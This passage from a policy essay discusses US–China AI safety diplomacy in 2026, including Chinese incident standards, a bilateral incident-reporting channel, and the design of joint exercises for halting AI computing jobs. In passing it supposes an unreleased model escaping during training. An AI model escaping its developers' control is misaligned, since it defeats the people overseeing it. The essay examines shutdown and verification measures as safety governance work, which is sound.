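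In September 2025, the technical committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards issued more detailed guidelines. They sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They also call for companies to prepare for emergencies and assess their own response afterwards.

These rules mostly cover harmful content and ordinary security failures at services already in use, so they are poorly suited to an unreleased model that escapes during training. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the company Concordia AI is more relevant because it sets "red lines" for dangerous abilities, and crossing one can lead to restrictions on further development.

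American officials could use the Chinese phases and severity levels in a joint exercise instead of asking China to adopt a foreign procedure. This would make the roles more equal and show whether an incident that one country grades as severe seems minor to the other.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The US and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI safety. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports a proposal from the talks for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

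After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the countries also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises.

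Most of the procedure was still missing. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what the next talks should settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

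The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that pre-release duties are the natural next subject, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. A halt exercise would fall between pre-release duties and an incident channel, since it prepares for an incident that has not happened.

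Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), records Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Xinhua report does not mention that agreement, so the two governments may give it different weight.

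The same week brought reasons for distrust. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the chip restrictions would test the improvement in relations.

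If the United States and its allies had rehearsed a halt on their own that week, Chinese officials could easily have taken it for the next stage of the chip restrictions. A joint test of the new channel would have been much harder to misread, because both governments had already agreed to create the channel.

### What organisers can choose

Advance notice is the simplest precaution, but it conflicts with the need for surprise. Organisers can mostly avoid this conflict by giving the rival government a two-week window for the exercise while keeping the date from their own duty officers. They should then message the rival when the exercise starts and when it ends. The Stockholm rules allowed surprise exercises to begin without advance notice, and Russia later abused this.

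Observers are useful only if they can see something a cheat would want to hide. They learn nothing about other computing centres from a guided tour of one. The Stockholm Document's compulsory inspections are a better model because the inspectors chose where to go. Governments will probably not accept such inspections at their most important AI sites yet, but they might allow a few short visits to check whether a site's power use matches the declared figures.

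Giving each country the same roles would answer the complaint that a halt exercise rehearses control over another country. Each should stop one of its own computing jobs, inspect one of the other's, and face an accusation that turns out to be false. If the invented accident always happens in a Chinese laboratory, Chinese officials will reasonably conclude that the exercise is aimed at China.

A neutral host could solve part of the secrecy problem. If a third country provided 1,000 chips for the exercise job, neither power would have to reveal how its own computing centres work. But the exercise would not test the shutdown systems that matter most, the ones in those centres, so a neutral site would be suitable for training inspectors but a poor substitute for later tests there.

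Some experts support starting small. At an October event at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", beginning with incidents that are already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding limits on either side. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports all three views. Lewis's objection counts against copying the Stockholm rules in full, but a monthly test message would need neither a shared view of the risks nor much data.

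### Evidence that would decide the question

None of these cases involved an AI halt, and the two most like a contest between rivals suggest caution. The best evidence would be how a rival acts after an exercise.

| What to watch | Sign of reassurance | Sign of alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Replies on the incident channel | They become faster, including at night | They become slower or purely formal |
| The next exercise | The rival attends and offers to host | The rival stays away or holds a competing one |
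| Information about computing | The rival shares more power readings | The rival moves chips or restricts data |
| Incident reports | The rival reports events outsiders had missed | The rival reports only what the press has found |

Other events could cause any of these changes. A rival that stopped answering after new chip restrictions might be protesting them. Governments should therefore record response times for several months before the first exercise, and begin with tests they can repeat often.

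Researchers could also test design choices before anyone holds an exercise. They could give former Chinese and American officials a description of a halt exercise, with half of each group reading a version that includes advance notice and foreign observers. If those features reduced the share who found the exercise threatening from 50 to 30 per cent, about 90 people per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. Former officials may react more calmly than serving ones, but a large difference in reactions to the two versions would still help organisers choose between them.

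After a real exercise, observers from each country should write down what they thought was happening, and only then compare notes. Historians still lack such a record of what Soviet leaders thought during NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983.
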